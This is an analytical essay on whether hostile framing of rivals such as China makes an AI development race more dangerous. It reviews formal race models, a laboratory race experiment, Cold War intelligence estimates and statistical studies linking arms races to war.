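In the Armstrong model with known capabilities, a larger lead never makes the race more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found a case where it does in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft from 2022. They model two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state that fully masters the technology can win without risk.

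An example with a single attempt shows why the side that is behind might not wait. Suppose it is sure to lose unless it deploys now, and deploying gives it a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing anyway. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of e, its enmity, then its expected loss is e if it waits and 0.2 + 0.5e if it deploys. It should deploy if e is above 0.4. If its chance of winning is only 2% and the risk of disaster is still 20%, it should deploy only if e is above about 0.91.

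In the full model, the laggard likewise competes only if it is both hostile and capable enough. If it does compete, the race can become safer when it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a technology it understands better. If it is only moderately hostile or far behind, it waits, and the risk rises once it catches up. Higher enmity sometimes makes no difference in this model, but it never makes the race safer.

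This suggests that chip controls could make the race safer if they push a hostile China from close behind to hopelessly far behind, but more dangerous if they push it from level to slightly behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn against applying the result too generally, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better than changing the gap.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows how safety research can backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard can hold off when deploying its most powerful version carries a risk of disaster between about 17% and 20%. If researchers reduce the risk to just below 17%, both states always deploy, and the total danger rises. Very hostile states are more likely to deploy anyway, so making their technology safer is more likely to help. Sharing safety research may therefore do more good between bitter enemies than between mild rivals, although bitter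 enemies are less likely to share it.

### Luck and secrecy

Knowing more about the other side can make a race more dangerous. In the Armstrong model, suppose two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
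| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Halving enmity helps in every case, but how much it helps depends on what the teams know.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a higher score makes victory more likely but not certain. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance when decisiveness is 5, and more than 99% when it is 50. Without any luck, the model gives the same Δ/e formula.

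States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, it becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6. So if progress in AI still depends heavily on luck, letting each side see the other's progress could make the race safer even though they dislike each other.

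Higher enmity never increases safety in this model either. But a highly decisive race can become extremely dangerous while enmity is still low. In such a race, hostile framing might add little to the danger, because even rivals with little enmity would already be skimping on safety.

The model also gives some support to the hostile picture. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster, since democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. If so, races that involve autocracies are more dangerous, partly because a democracy lowers its own safety in response to a careless rival. But the model assumes this difference in how much they care, and the assumption may not hold for AI.

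### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them in a simple race for money and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each player ran a company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved it forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

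The player who had gone furthest won 100 points (£2), far more than any single round paid. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that chance.

On average, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but this did not happen. Each person's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, also did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

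They then looked for other patterns, and the most robust predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous choice. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round and were in an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in that round.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates were reversed, and that player was more likely to choose Unsafe again when ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

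If the patterns hold up, they fit the critics' claim that a rival takes risks when it sees the other side taking them. But the players were strangers who knew nothing about each other's values, so hostile framing wasn't needed to produce this behaviour, which supports the view that incentives drive the race. Unlike a disaster in an AI race, which could hurt everyone, a setback in the game hurt only the winner.

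A future experiment could test the effect of enmity directly. Researchers could pay the loser a share of the prize whenever the winner avoided a setback, with a smaller share in some groups. They could also tell half the players that their opponent was hostile, and see whether this changed behaviour as much as a smaller share did.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes deterrence. A laggard with nuclear weapons might stop the leader from exploiting its victory, which would make defeat less frightening. It might also threaten to attack the leader's data centres before the race ended. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, point to proposals for using such threats to sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Hostile framing could make these threats more believable, but also more likely to be carried out.

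Most of the models also leave out repeated dealings. Teams in the Armstrong model choose their level of safety only once. The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* make many choices, but they respond only to how much each side currently knows, so they can't reward past restraint or punish past recklessness.

Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can change speed at any time and can see each other's progress. If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. If the risk is high, mutual restraint is stable and racing is not. In between, both are stable, and what happens depends on what each side expects the other to do, as in Rousseau's stag hunt. Hostile framing could therefore matter most in this middle range. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for longer before release.

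Models of two states ignore competition inside each state. The Armstrong formula can be extended to show why this matters, though the paper doesn't do so. A leader with several rivals has to stay ahead of all of them, so its safety is set by the lowest value of Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. Suppose an American company leads a Chinese company by 0.2 and another American company by 0.05, and that enmity is 1 between the leader and the Chinese company and 0.2 between the two American companies. Δ/e is then 0.2 for the Chinese rival and 0.25 for the American one, so the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

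Doubling the lead over the Chinese company, or halving that company's enmity, would allow a safety of 0.4. But the American rival still limits safety to 0.25, so the chance of disaster falls only to 75%. On these numbers, neither chip controls nor friendlier relations with China would reduce the risk much unless something also slowed the race at home.

No model explains how a speech or a lobbying letter would change enmity. The number used for enmity combines dislike of the rival with the amount of power at stake. As Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners in a race to build a new fighter jet, because they would lose little by coming second. High enmity in an AI race could therefore reflect the stakes more than the rival's values.

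Researchers could measure enmity by asking survey respondents what chance of an AI disaster they would accept to turn certain defeat by China into an American victory. If those who had just read a neutral description of the CCP accepted 30% and those who had just read a hostile one accepted 40%, researchers could use the models to convert the difference into a change in risk. With a gap of 0.2, the same shift among the laggard's leaders would raise the chance of disaster from 33% to 50%.

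## How well past rivals' aims were read

The race models take beliefs about a rival as given. Real governments form those beliefs from spies, photographs, speeches and guesswork, and historians can now check some of them against what the rival was doing. Belfield and Ruhl (2022) argue in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that Americans have twice raced against a rival that was not racing, first Nazi Germany in the 1940s and then the Soviet Union in the 1950s. They fear that this will happen again with China and AI.

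Belfield and Ruhl call an aggressive Chinese Communist Party a "very real" threat, and they mostly criticize bad estimates of rivals' capabilities. But estimates of what a rival wants can also be wrong, and the people who make them may benefit from a particular conclusion.

### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists when war broke out. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. He and other refugee scientists feared that Hitler would be the only leader to have one.

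The American scientists judged Hitler's values correctly but wrongly believed he was racing to build a bomb. As Belfield and Ruhl recount, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments chief and his physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers. Belfield and Ruhl still think the American scientists were right to go ahead with their own programme in 1942, given how little they knew.

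The scientists' view of Nazi values probably didn't cause their mistake about German capability, but it made even a small chance of a German bomb worth acting on. Einstein later regretted the mistake about capability, but not his opinion of the Nazis. In 1947 he told Newsweek that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb", a remark that Emery-Xu and colleagues quote.

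In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. By then the American project employed more than 100,000 people. The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were considering how the bomb might help them deal with Moscow. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because the original reason for the work had gone, but nearly everyone else stayed. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

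The refugees who first warned of a German atomic bomb had no large organisation to protect, but by 1944 the Manhattan Project had become one. Its work continued for other reasons even after the Americans had an accurate picture of the German programme, which gives some reason to doubt that understanding a rival better would end a race.

### The bomber gap

At a Soviet air display in 1955, the same ten heavy bombers apparently flew past the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, they looked like at least twenty, which by the usual rules of thumb meant up to forty in service. Between 1955 and 1957, American analysts forecast a force of 700 to 800. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by the former CIA analyst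 Garthoff.

The analysts had little evidence, so they worked out what Soviet leaders ought to want. In a 1956 estimate, they assumed that Moscow would think it essential to be able to attack American nuclear forces, and that it would have to rely mainly on aircraft until its missiles improved. They concluded that it would put substantial effort into long-range bombers, but admitted that they could not be confident about this.

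American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 700 medium bombers, which could reach Europe but not most of America, and by 1960 it had more than twice as many. If they had simply thought the worst of the Soviet Union, they should have overestimated all its bombers. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging. The analysts cared most about attacks on America and assumed that Soviet planners had the same priorities, when Moscow was also worried about the NATO forces near its borders.

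Better evidence corrected the larger error fairly quickly. American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in 1956. According to a memorandum by the president's son, John Eisenhower, the forecast of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1960 fell from 400–600 in the 1957 estimate to 100–200 a year later. The photographs also helped the White House refuse the Air Force's requests for more bombers.

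### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. That December, American agencies estimated that it could have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961. In February 1960 they issued a lower forecast, from which the Air Force partly dissented. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history, compare both forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

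| Middle of the year | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The two forecasts rested on different views of Soviet aims. Most of the agencies thought Moscow wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if it saw one coming, while the head of Air Force intelligence thought Moscow wanted decisive superiority. This disagreement made no real difference for 1961, since both forecasts were at least 35 times too high. For 1963 the Air Force was wrong by a factor of seven and the other agencies by a factor of four or five, so the darker view of Soviet aims made the error worse but did not cause most of it.

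That source was ignorance. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) explains that analysts could not search most of the Soviet Union, and so refused to treat a lack of evidence for missiles as evidence that there were none. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took advantage of this by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. But the Soviet leadership seems to have decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of its bulky first missiles and wait for a better design. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who thinks AI is especially open to this sort of bluff because progress is relatively easy to fake.

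Thinking about Soviet intentions sometimes made Americans less afraid. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor said there was no missile gap, because analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do as well as what they could do. Some senators suspected that the administration had changed its method to get a more comfortable answer. But there was no missile gap, and even the new forecast of Soviet missiles was far too high.

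By September 1961, satellite photographs had settled most of the argument over the number of Soviet missiles. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the true figure. The Air Force still estimated about 50 launchers and forecast 250. One of its four reasons was that "the USSR's current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability".

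That is the clearest example in these records of analysts inferring a rival's weapons from its hostility, and the inference helped produce a forecast almost three times too high. But the Air Force also stood to gain from a high forecast, since it would operate most of the bombers and missiles Congress bought in response. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records the previous year's forecasts for mid-1963: 700 missiles from the Air Force, 400 from the CIA, and 200 from the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, though, because the State Department's analysts also tended to give high estimates, and their department had no missiles to buy.

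### The opposite mistake

In the mid-1960s US intelligence agencies began to underestimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. In 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970, and the actual number was 1,371. They had assumed that Moscow wanted only a satisfactory deterrent, which a few hundred well-protected missiles could provide. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, since the United States was building more than 1,000 missiles and also said it wanted a deterrent.

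This time analysts forecast too low because they took a milder view of Soviet aims. The Air Force's forecast of 600 to 900 was also too low, but closer. The Air Force tended to guess higher than everyone else, which made it less accurate in 1961 and more accurate in 1964.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s these low forecasts had embarrassed the CIA, and critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, wanted outsiders to review its work. In 1976 the agency's director, George Bush, agreed. The best-known group of reviewers, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, came to be called Team B. Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the organisers deliberately picked people with "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The team had twelve weeks to decide whether the evidence supported a case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies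 thought.

Team B argued that the agencies relied too heavily on satellites and other technical sources, and filled the gaps by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It gave more weight to Soviet doctrine and history, and concluded that Soviet leaders sought global dominance, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and were building the forces to do so.

The agencies shared parts of that picture. In January 1977 they issued their own estimate, also called *Soviet Strategic Objectives*. They agreed that Soviet leaders saw a continuing struggle between two systems and expected theirs to win, and that Moscow didn't want a lasting balance of power. But they attributed Moscow's outlook to defensive as well as expansionist traditions, and were divided over whether it thought a nuclear war was winnable. People who agreed that Soviet values were hostile could still disagree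 about what the Soviet Union would build or do.

Team B's weapons forecasts were inaccurate. It expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It also overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and predicted a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It saw no sign that the weak Soviet economy would limit the build-up, though Soviet leaders had just cut the growth of military spending. Like John Foster Dulles, Team B could also treat reassuring news as a warning. It found no evidence that Moscow was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and Garthoff says it treated this as ominous.

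It is harder to say how wrong Team B was about Soviet intentions. Team B warned that within ten years Moscow might feel strong enough to challenge vital Western interests by force. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, but ten years after the report Mikhail Gorbachev was calling for radical disarmament. Garthoff thinks the documents can't fully settle what earlier Soviet leaders believed, though he knows of no evidence that they ever thought they could win a nuclear war.

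Team B comes close to an experiment on whether beliefs about a rival's values distort estimates. Its members saw the same data as the agencies, began with more pessimistic beliefs about the rival and ended with higher forecasts. But unlike the agencies, they were also assigned to look for a more threatening interpretation. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the choice of members had determined the outcome in advance. The committee still thought that outside review was legitimate and that some of Team B's technical criticisms were valid.

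Each side accused the other of having a stake in the answer. Team B thought the agencies played down the build-up partly to protect détente and arms talks. Some of the people behind Team B were organising a campaign against détente at the time. Garthoff had worked on Soviet estimates himself, so he isn't neutral either, but his count of Backfires doesn't depend on his politics.

The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still praises Team B for exposing mirror-imaging, and says American analysts make the same mistake today. That may be true even though Team B's own forecasts were poor. But analysts can't tell from this warning which way to correct their estimates. A rival that thinks differently from Americans may be more aggressive or more frightened than they expect.

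### A programme the West missed

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how dangerous it can be to think too well of a rival. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

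American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention after an outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. But Western governments did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. They had underestimated both what the Soviet Union could do and what it was willing to do. Many Western officials thought biological weapons had little military value, so they could easily assume that Moscow was also glad to be rid of them. Governments that wanted arms control to succeed had another reason to give little weight to weak evidence.

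Anyone who had predicted that the Soviet leadership would sign a treaty and cheat would have been right, but general distrust was no help in working out where to look. Team B wrote ten papers on Soviet military programmes, including one on civil defence, and none was about biological weapons. Its assignment was to review an estimate of strategic forces, so the omission was not exactly an oversight, but it does show that even the people who thought worst of Moscow were focused on missiles.

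Many Soviet officials, for their part, wrongly believed that the Americans were cheating too and had only pretended to close their programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed this until he toured American sites in late 1991. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Soviet biologists cited the danger of the United States catching up as a reason to put performance ahead of safety.

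A false belief about American intentions therefore helped sustain a Soviet violation. The belief also suited the people whose institutes and careers depended on the programme, so it may have been more an excuse than a cause. The convention provided for no inspections, so neither side had a good way to check whether the other was complying.

### The cost of being wrong

When American analysts were unsure, they leaned towards the worst plausible case. Garthoff explains that they thought an underestimate could lead to disaster, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. Suppose that failing to prepare for a real threat does 100 units of harm and preparing for an imaginary one does 10. Preparing is then worthwhile if the threat has more than about a 9% chance of being real. If needless preparation also provokes the rival, and so does 40 units of harm, the chance has to be above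 about 29%.

Garthoff says the analysts treated Soviet forces as a fixed fact to discover, and hardly ever asked whether those forces were partly a response to American ones. Between 1963 and 1967 the United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers, and over the next five years the Soviet Union added 1,050. The timing fits a Soviet response, although Moscow might have wanted to catch up even without the American buildup.

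Belfield and Ruhl argue that the main harm of overestimating a rival is that new weapons arrive early. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944 and produced secrets that Soviet spies could steal. They also say the missile gap hastened the arrival of ICBMs, which leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. That seems too strong, because the Air Force was already developing its Atlas missile before Sputnik. Fear of a gap probably enlarged and sped up a programme that would have existed anyway.

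The Cold War underestimates did less damage than one might expect. Although the agencies missed much of the Soviet missile build-up of the late 1960s, the United States still had 9,200 long-range warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000 in 1980. In 1962 the agencies unanimously judged that Moscow probably would not put missiles in Cuba, but a U-2 found them before all of them were ready. Nobody used the Soviet biological weapons in a war. The West was partly lucky in each case, though. The misreading of Hitler in the 1930s shows how much damage an underestimate can do without such luck.

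Soviet analysts erred too. Garthoff says the limited evidence suggests they considerably exaggerated the West's strength and appetite for war, a habit that became especially dangerous during the 1983 war scare. Most of the available estimates are American, so it is hard to tell which side misread the other more.

### The mistakes people remember

Famous errors are a poor sample of all estimates, because correct estimates rarely become famous. Belfield and Ruhl chose two cases because the fear was mistaken. Between 1954 and early 1957, American agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly correct. In 1960 they re-examined Khrushchev's claim to have 3.6 million soldiers, well below their own figure, and decided that he was telling the truth.

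Successful deterrence can also make a correct reading of a rival look mistaken afterwards. If Soviet leaders had wanted to attack Western Europe and American forces had deterred them, their restraint would now make the fear seem exaggerated. And if a state hid a programme so well that nobody ever found it, historians can't count the failure to detect it as an underestimate.

Garthoff's history is more useful than a list of famous mistakes because it follows the same agencies as they answered the same question nearly every year. They greatly overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs from 1957 to 1961 and greatly underestimated it for most of the 1960s. American officials remained hostile to communism throughout, so their opinion of Soviet values can't explain why the error changed direction. The evidence had changed, and so had the agencies' judgement of how many missiles Moscow wanted.

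## Arms races, hostile images and war

The United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other's forces for decades without going to war, but one rivalry can't show whether arms races are less dangerous than they look. Political scientists have collected hundreds of disputes between states since 1816 and counted how many ended in war, with and without an arms race beforehand.

### Counting races and wars

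Michael Wallace started the argument in 1979 with a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers. For each dispute, he estimated how fast the two sides' military spending had been growing, multiplied the two rates, and counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

Other researchers could not reproduce Wallace's index, and they found two problems with his method. The product of two states' spending growth rates can be high even when only one of them is racing. If one state's spending grows by 20% a year and the other's by 2%, the product is 40, about the same as if both grew by 6.3%. Wallace also split the world wars into pairs of countries. When three great powers fight two others, there are six pairs, so a single war can count as six cases of a race leading to war.

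Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, recoded the disputes and changed the definition. He counted a race only if both sides had raised military spending by an average of at least 8% a year over the previous three years. Most of Wallace's effect disappeared:

| | Disputes after a race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
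| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

The difference Diehl found could easily be due to chance. But with only 12 disputes that followed an arms race, he could also have missed a real effect. Two more wars among those 12 would have raised the rate of war from 25% to 42%.

The last row comes from *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997), which tried several combinations of arms race measures and dispute lists. The row uses Diehl's measure on a larger set of disputes. Of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race, 14 led to war, compared with about 6 expected if races had nothing to do with war. Sample found a significant link between arms races and war in every combination, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars changed the results little.

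Diehl also noted that almost 77% of the wars he studied began without a prior arms race. Arms races are rare, so most wars will start without one even if races are dangerous. In Sample's data, 17 of the 31 wars began without a prior race, yet disputes that followed a race were three times as likely as other disputes to end in war.

The results also depend on how long after a dispute researchers look for war. Sample found that many disputes Wallace and Diehl had counted as ending peacefully were followed within five years by war between the same countries. Counting those later wars captures delayed effects of an arms race, but also includes wars that began for unrelated reasons.

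Motives are even harder to code. Two neighbours may both be arming against a third country, and their budgets would look just like those of two rivals arming against each other. Nioutsikos, who studies Greece and Turkey, warns that research on such pairs has stalled because data rarely capture the motives that turn parallel build-ups into an arms race.

### The disputes that never happened

A study that starts from a list of disputes can't show whether arms races prevent disputes. In *Arms Races and the Decision to Go to War*, the historian Strachan thinks that races very rarely lead to war and often deter it. If he is right, the cases where a race deterred war would be missing from the lists of disputes that Wallace, Diehl and Sample used, because nobody started a dispute in those cases.

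Here is how that could mislead. Take 100 pairs of rivals without a race and 100 with one, and suppose races frighten most of them out of starting quarrels:

| | Pairs | Disputes | Wars | Wars per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 100 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Race | 100 | 10 | 3 | 30% |

Someone who looked only at disputes would conclude that races triple the risk of war, when in this invented example they reduce it.

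Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified arms races without looking at whether a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, meaning pairs of states that regarded each other as threatening enemies. They found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, and found no sign of deterrence. Their study is better evidence than the earlier counts. It also holds hostile images roughly constant, because every pair already saw each other as enemies.

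Nuclear weapons may change the pattern. *Racing Towards Risk* (2025), a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), concludes that nuclear arms races have not inevitably led to nuclear war, though they carry other risks. But there have been very few nuclear arms races, and a single one ending in nuclear war would matter more than all those that did not.

### Symptom or cause

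In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers needed to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be direct if the weapons themselves made leaders more willing to fight, for instance by making them fear a surprise attack. It would be indirect if the race led to war through something else, such as the growing influence of hardliners. It would be spurious if an older dispute, perhaps over territory, caused both the race and the war, in which case stopping the race would not reduce the danger.

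If the link between arms races and war is spurious, a hostile speech that accelerates an arms race doesn't make war more likely by doing so, although it might still worsen the underlying dispute.

Later studies disagree. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl argued in 2011 that researchers should treat arms races as part of rivalry, and doubted how much the races add to the risk of war. Sample split her data by period and by whether the states were rivals, and reported in 2012 that mutual build-ups still raised the risk of war for both rivals and non-rivals. But rivalries differ in intensity. If the most bitter rivals are the most likely both to race and to fight, dividing states into rivals and others will not fully separate the effect of arms races from that of rivalry.

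Hostility alone may not be enough to start an arms race. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* points out that races are expensive, so two states that merely feel threatened should prefer to settle first. Its statistical tests suggest that races are most likely when states are uncertain about each other and have something important to fight over. On this view, a race is partly a way for each state to find out how strong and determined the other is.

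The 1930s show how an arms race can hasten a war without being its main cause. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, Germany's rivals sped up their arms programmes after the Munich agreement of 1938, and by 1939 Hitler accepted that delay would now favour them. The race gave him a reason to fight sooner, but he wanted a war of conquest for other reasons.

In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) follow the military spending of 161 countries over 75 years. They find no rise in conflict in the first few years after spending goes up. A 12% increase in spending is associated with a 2% fall in the chance of conflict ten years later, which is only about half a percentage point, since countries in the data were in conflict 26% of the time. Governments also tend to arm when they expect conflict, which should make spending look more dangerous than it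 is. This makes the lack of a short-run rise stronger evidence that spending does not itself lead to conflict in those years.

Benmelech and Monteiro's study has not yet been peer reviewed, and most of the conflicts in it are civil wars. For pairs of countries, they find no significant effect on direct conflict between the two. They find an apparent deterrent effect only when they include indirect conflict, such as arming the other side's enemies, and that result rests on 61 conflicts. They also measure spending rather than arms races, so one country's build-up counts even if no other country responds.

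Benmelech and Monteiro find that the same 12% increase goes with 3.6% less conflict in the long run for democracies but 0.84% more for autocracies. They take this as a sign that some build-ups are meant to deter and others to attack. This gives some support to worrying more about an autocratic rival's weapons. However, the estimate includes civil wars, and an autocracy that arms to suppress its own people may not threaten its neighbours.

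### Ideological distance

Polls show that ordinary people fear a weapon more when an autocracy owns it. The political scientist Mark Haas has looked for the same pattern among leaders. His *Ideologies and International Relations* (2012) summarises research from his 2005 book on the great powers from 1789 to 1989. He defines an ideology as leaders' preferences for how to order the political world, such as elections or one-party rule, capitalism or socialism. The further apart two governments' preferences are, the more likely their leaders are to see each other as threats.

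Haas gives two reasons. Leaders assume the worst about the intentions of a government with opposed principles, and expect a clash eventually even if the two governments are cooperating now. They also fear that the rival's success will encourage its sympathisers in their own country, perhaps to the point of revolution.

Haas's most persuasive evidence comes from comparing parties within the same country. He finds that parties often see a foreign state very differently at the same time, and that the party closest to it in ideology tends to fear it least. Both parties face the same foreign army, so its strength can't explain why they disagree.

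Some of Haas's cases are less clear. Britain and France failed to ally with the Soviet Union against Hitler in the 1930s, and Haas quotes a letter of March 1939 in which the British Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, confessed to "the most profound distrust of Russia" and its motives. In the full letter, which his biographer Keith Feiling published in 1946, Chamberlain also doubted that the Soviet army could sustain an effective offensive. Ideology and a low opinion of Soviet strength were both reasons to avoid an alliance. Winston Churchill wanted the alliance even though he was a lifelong enemy of communism.

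If Haas is right about the 1930s, hostile images made war more dangerous by keeping two governments from joining forces against a third that was worse, rather than by provoking the rival. Critics of the AI race rarely mention this mechanism.

Ideological enemies sometimes cooperate. Hitler and Stalin signed a pact in August 1939, and after Germany broke it in 1941, Britain allied with the Soviet Union within weeks. Haas (2021), in *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, argues that such alliances depend on how vulnerable each regime is to ideological change at home and on how the ideological differences among the states are arranged. He also thinks ideology can delay an alliance without preventing it. One of his examples is the slow alignment of the United States and China against the Soviet Union between 1972 and 1979.

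The claim that ideological differences delayed the alliance is hard to test, because nobody knows how quickly it would have formed without them. The dispute over Taiwan, Watergate and the struggle to succeed Mao also delayed closer relations between Washington and Beijing. A theory that allows enemies to ally early, late or never is of little use unless its conditions for each outcome are precise.

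States with similar governments also fight each other. Germany and Russia went to war in 1914 although their emperors were cousins who both believed in monarchy. China was a close Soviet ally in the 1950s and received huge Soviet aid, but the two countries fought on their border in 1969. Ten years later China invaded Vietnam, another communist state. In *Comity, Rivalry, and the Real Drivers of War*, Bellin (2025) uses the First World War to warn against attributing tension between the United States and China to ideology alone, and stresses the anxieties that arise when power shifts between rising and ruling states.

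The best evidence that similarity brings peace is that, as Haas notes, no two established liberal democracies have fought a war. But elections or trade, rather than shared beliefs, may explain this. Haas also measures how far apart leaders' principles were, not how harshly they spoke, and politer speeches would not bring the principles of a democracy and a one-party state closer together.

### Crowe, Sanderson and the German fleet

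On 1 January 1907 Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk at the British Foreign Office, completed a memorandum on relations with France and Germany. Germany had been building a battle fleet for several years, and Crowe offered two explanations of its behaviour. Germany might be deliberately seeking to dominate Europe and the seas, or it might have no such plan and be pursuing trade and influence wherever it saw an opening. Crowe concluded that Britain did not need to decide which was true, because a Germany that became powerful enough without a plan would be just as dangerous.

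This looks like structural realism before the theory had a name. But Crowe also judged Germany's character, comparing its demands over the years to those of a professional blackmailer who comes back for more each time his victim pays. His advice to make no more one-sided concessions relied on that judgement, because concessions might have satisfied a country that only wanted fair treatment. He had grown up in Germany and had a German mother and wife, so ignorance of the country doesn't explain his view.

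Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the Foreign Office's most senior official, answered in February. He went through Crowe's list of German offences and found innocent explanations for many of them. He thought Germany was a hard and often irritating bargainer but sometimes a helpful one, and that it would be unfortunate if Germans came to believe Britain would block them wherever they turned. He wrote that the Empire must look to a foreigner reading the British press like "some huge giant sprawling over the globe", with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without causing a scream.

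Crowe was right to be wary of the German fleet. In a secret memorandum of 1897, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had named Britain as Germany's most dangerous naval enemy, and he wanted enough battleships to make Britain afraid to risk a fight. This doesn't settle the disagreement between Crowe and Sanderson, because the security dilemma applied equally to both fleets.

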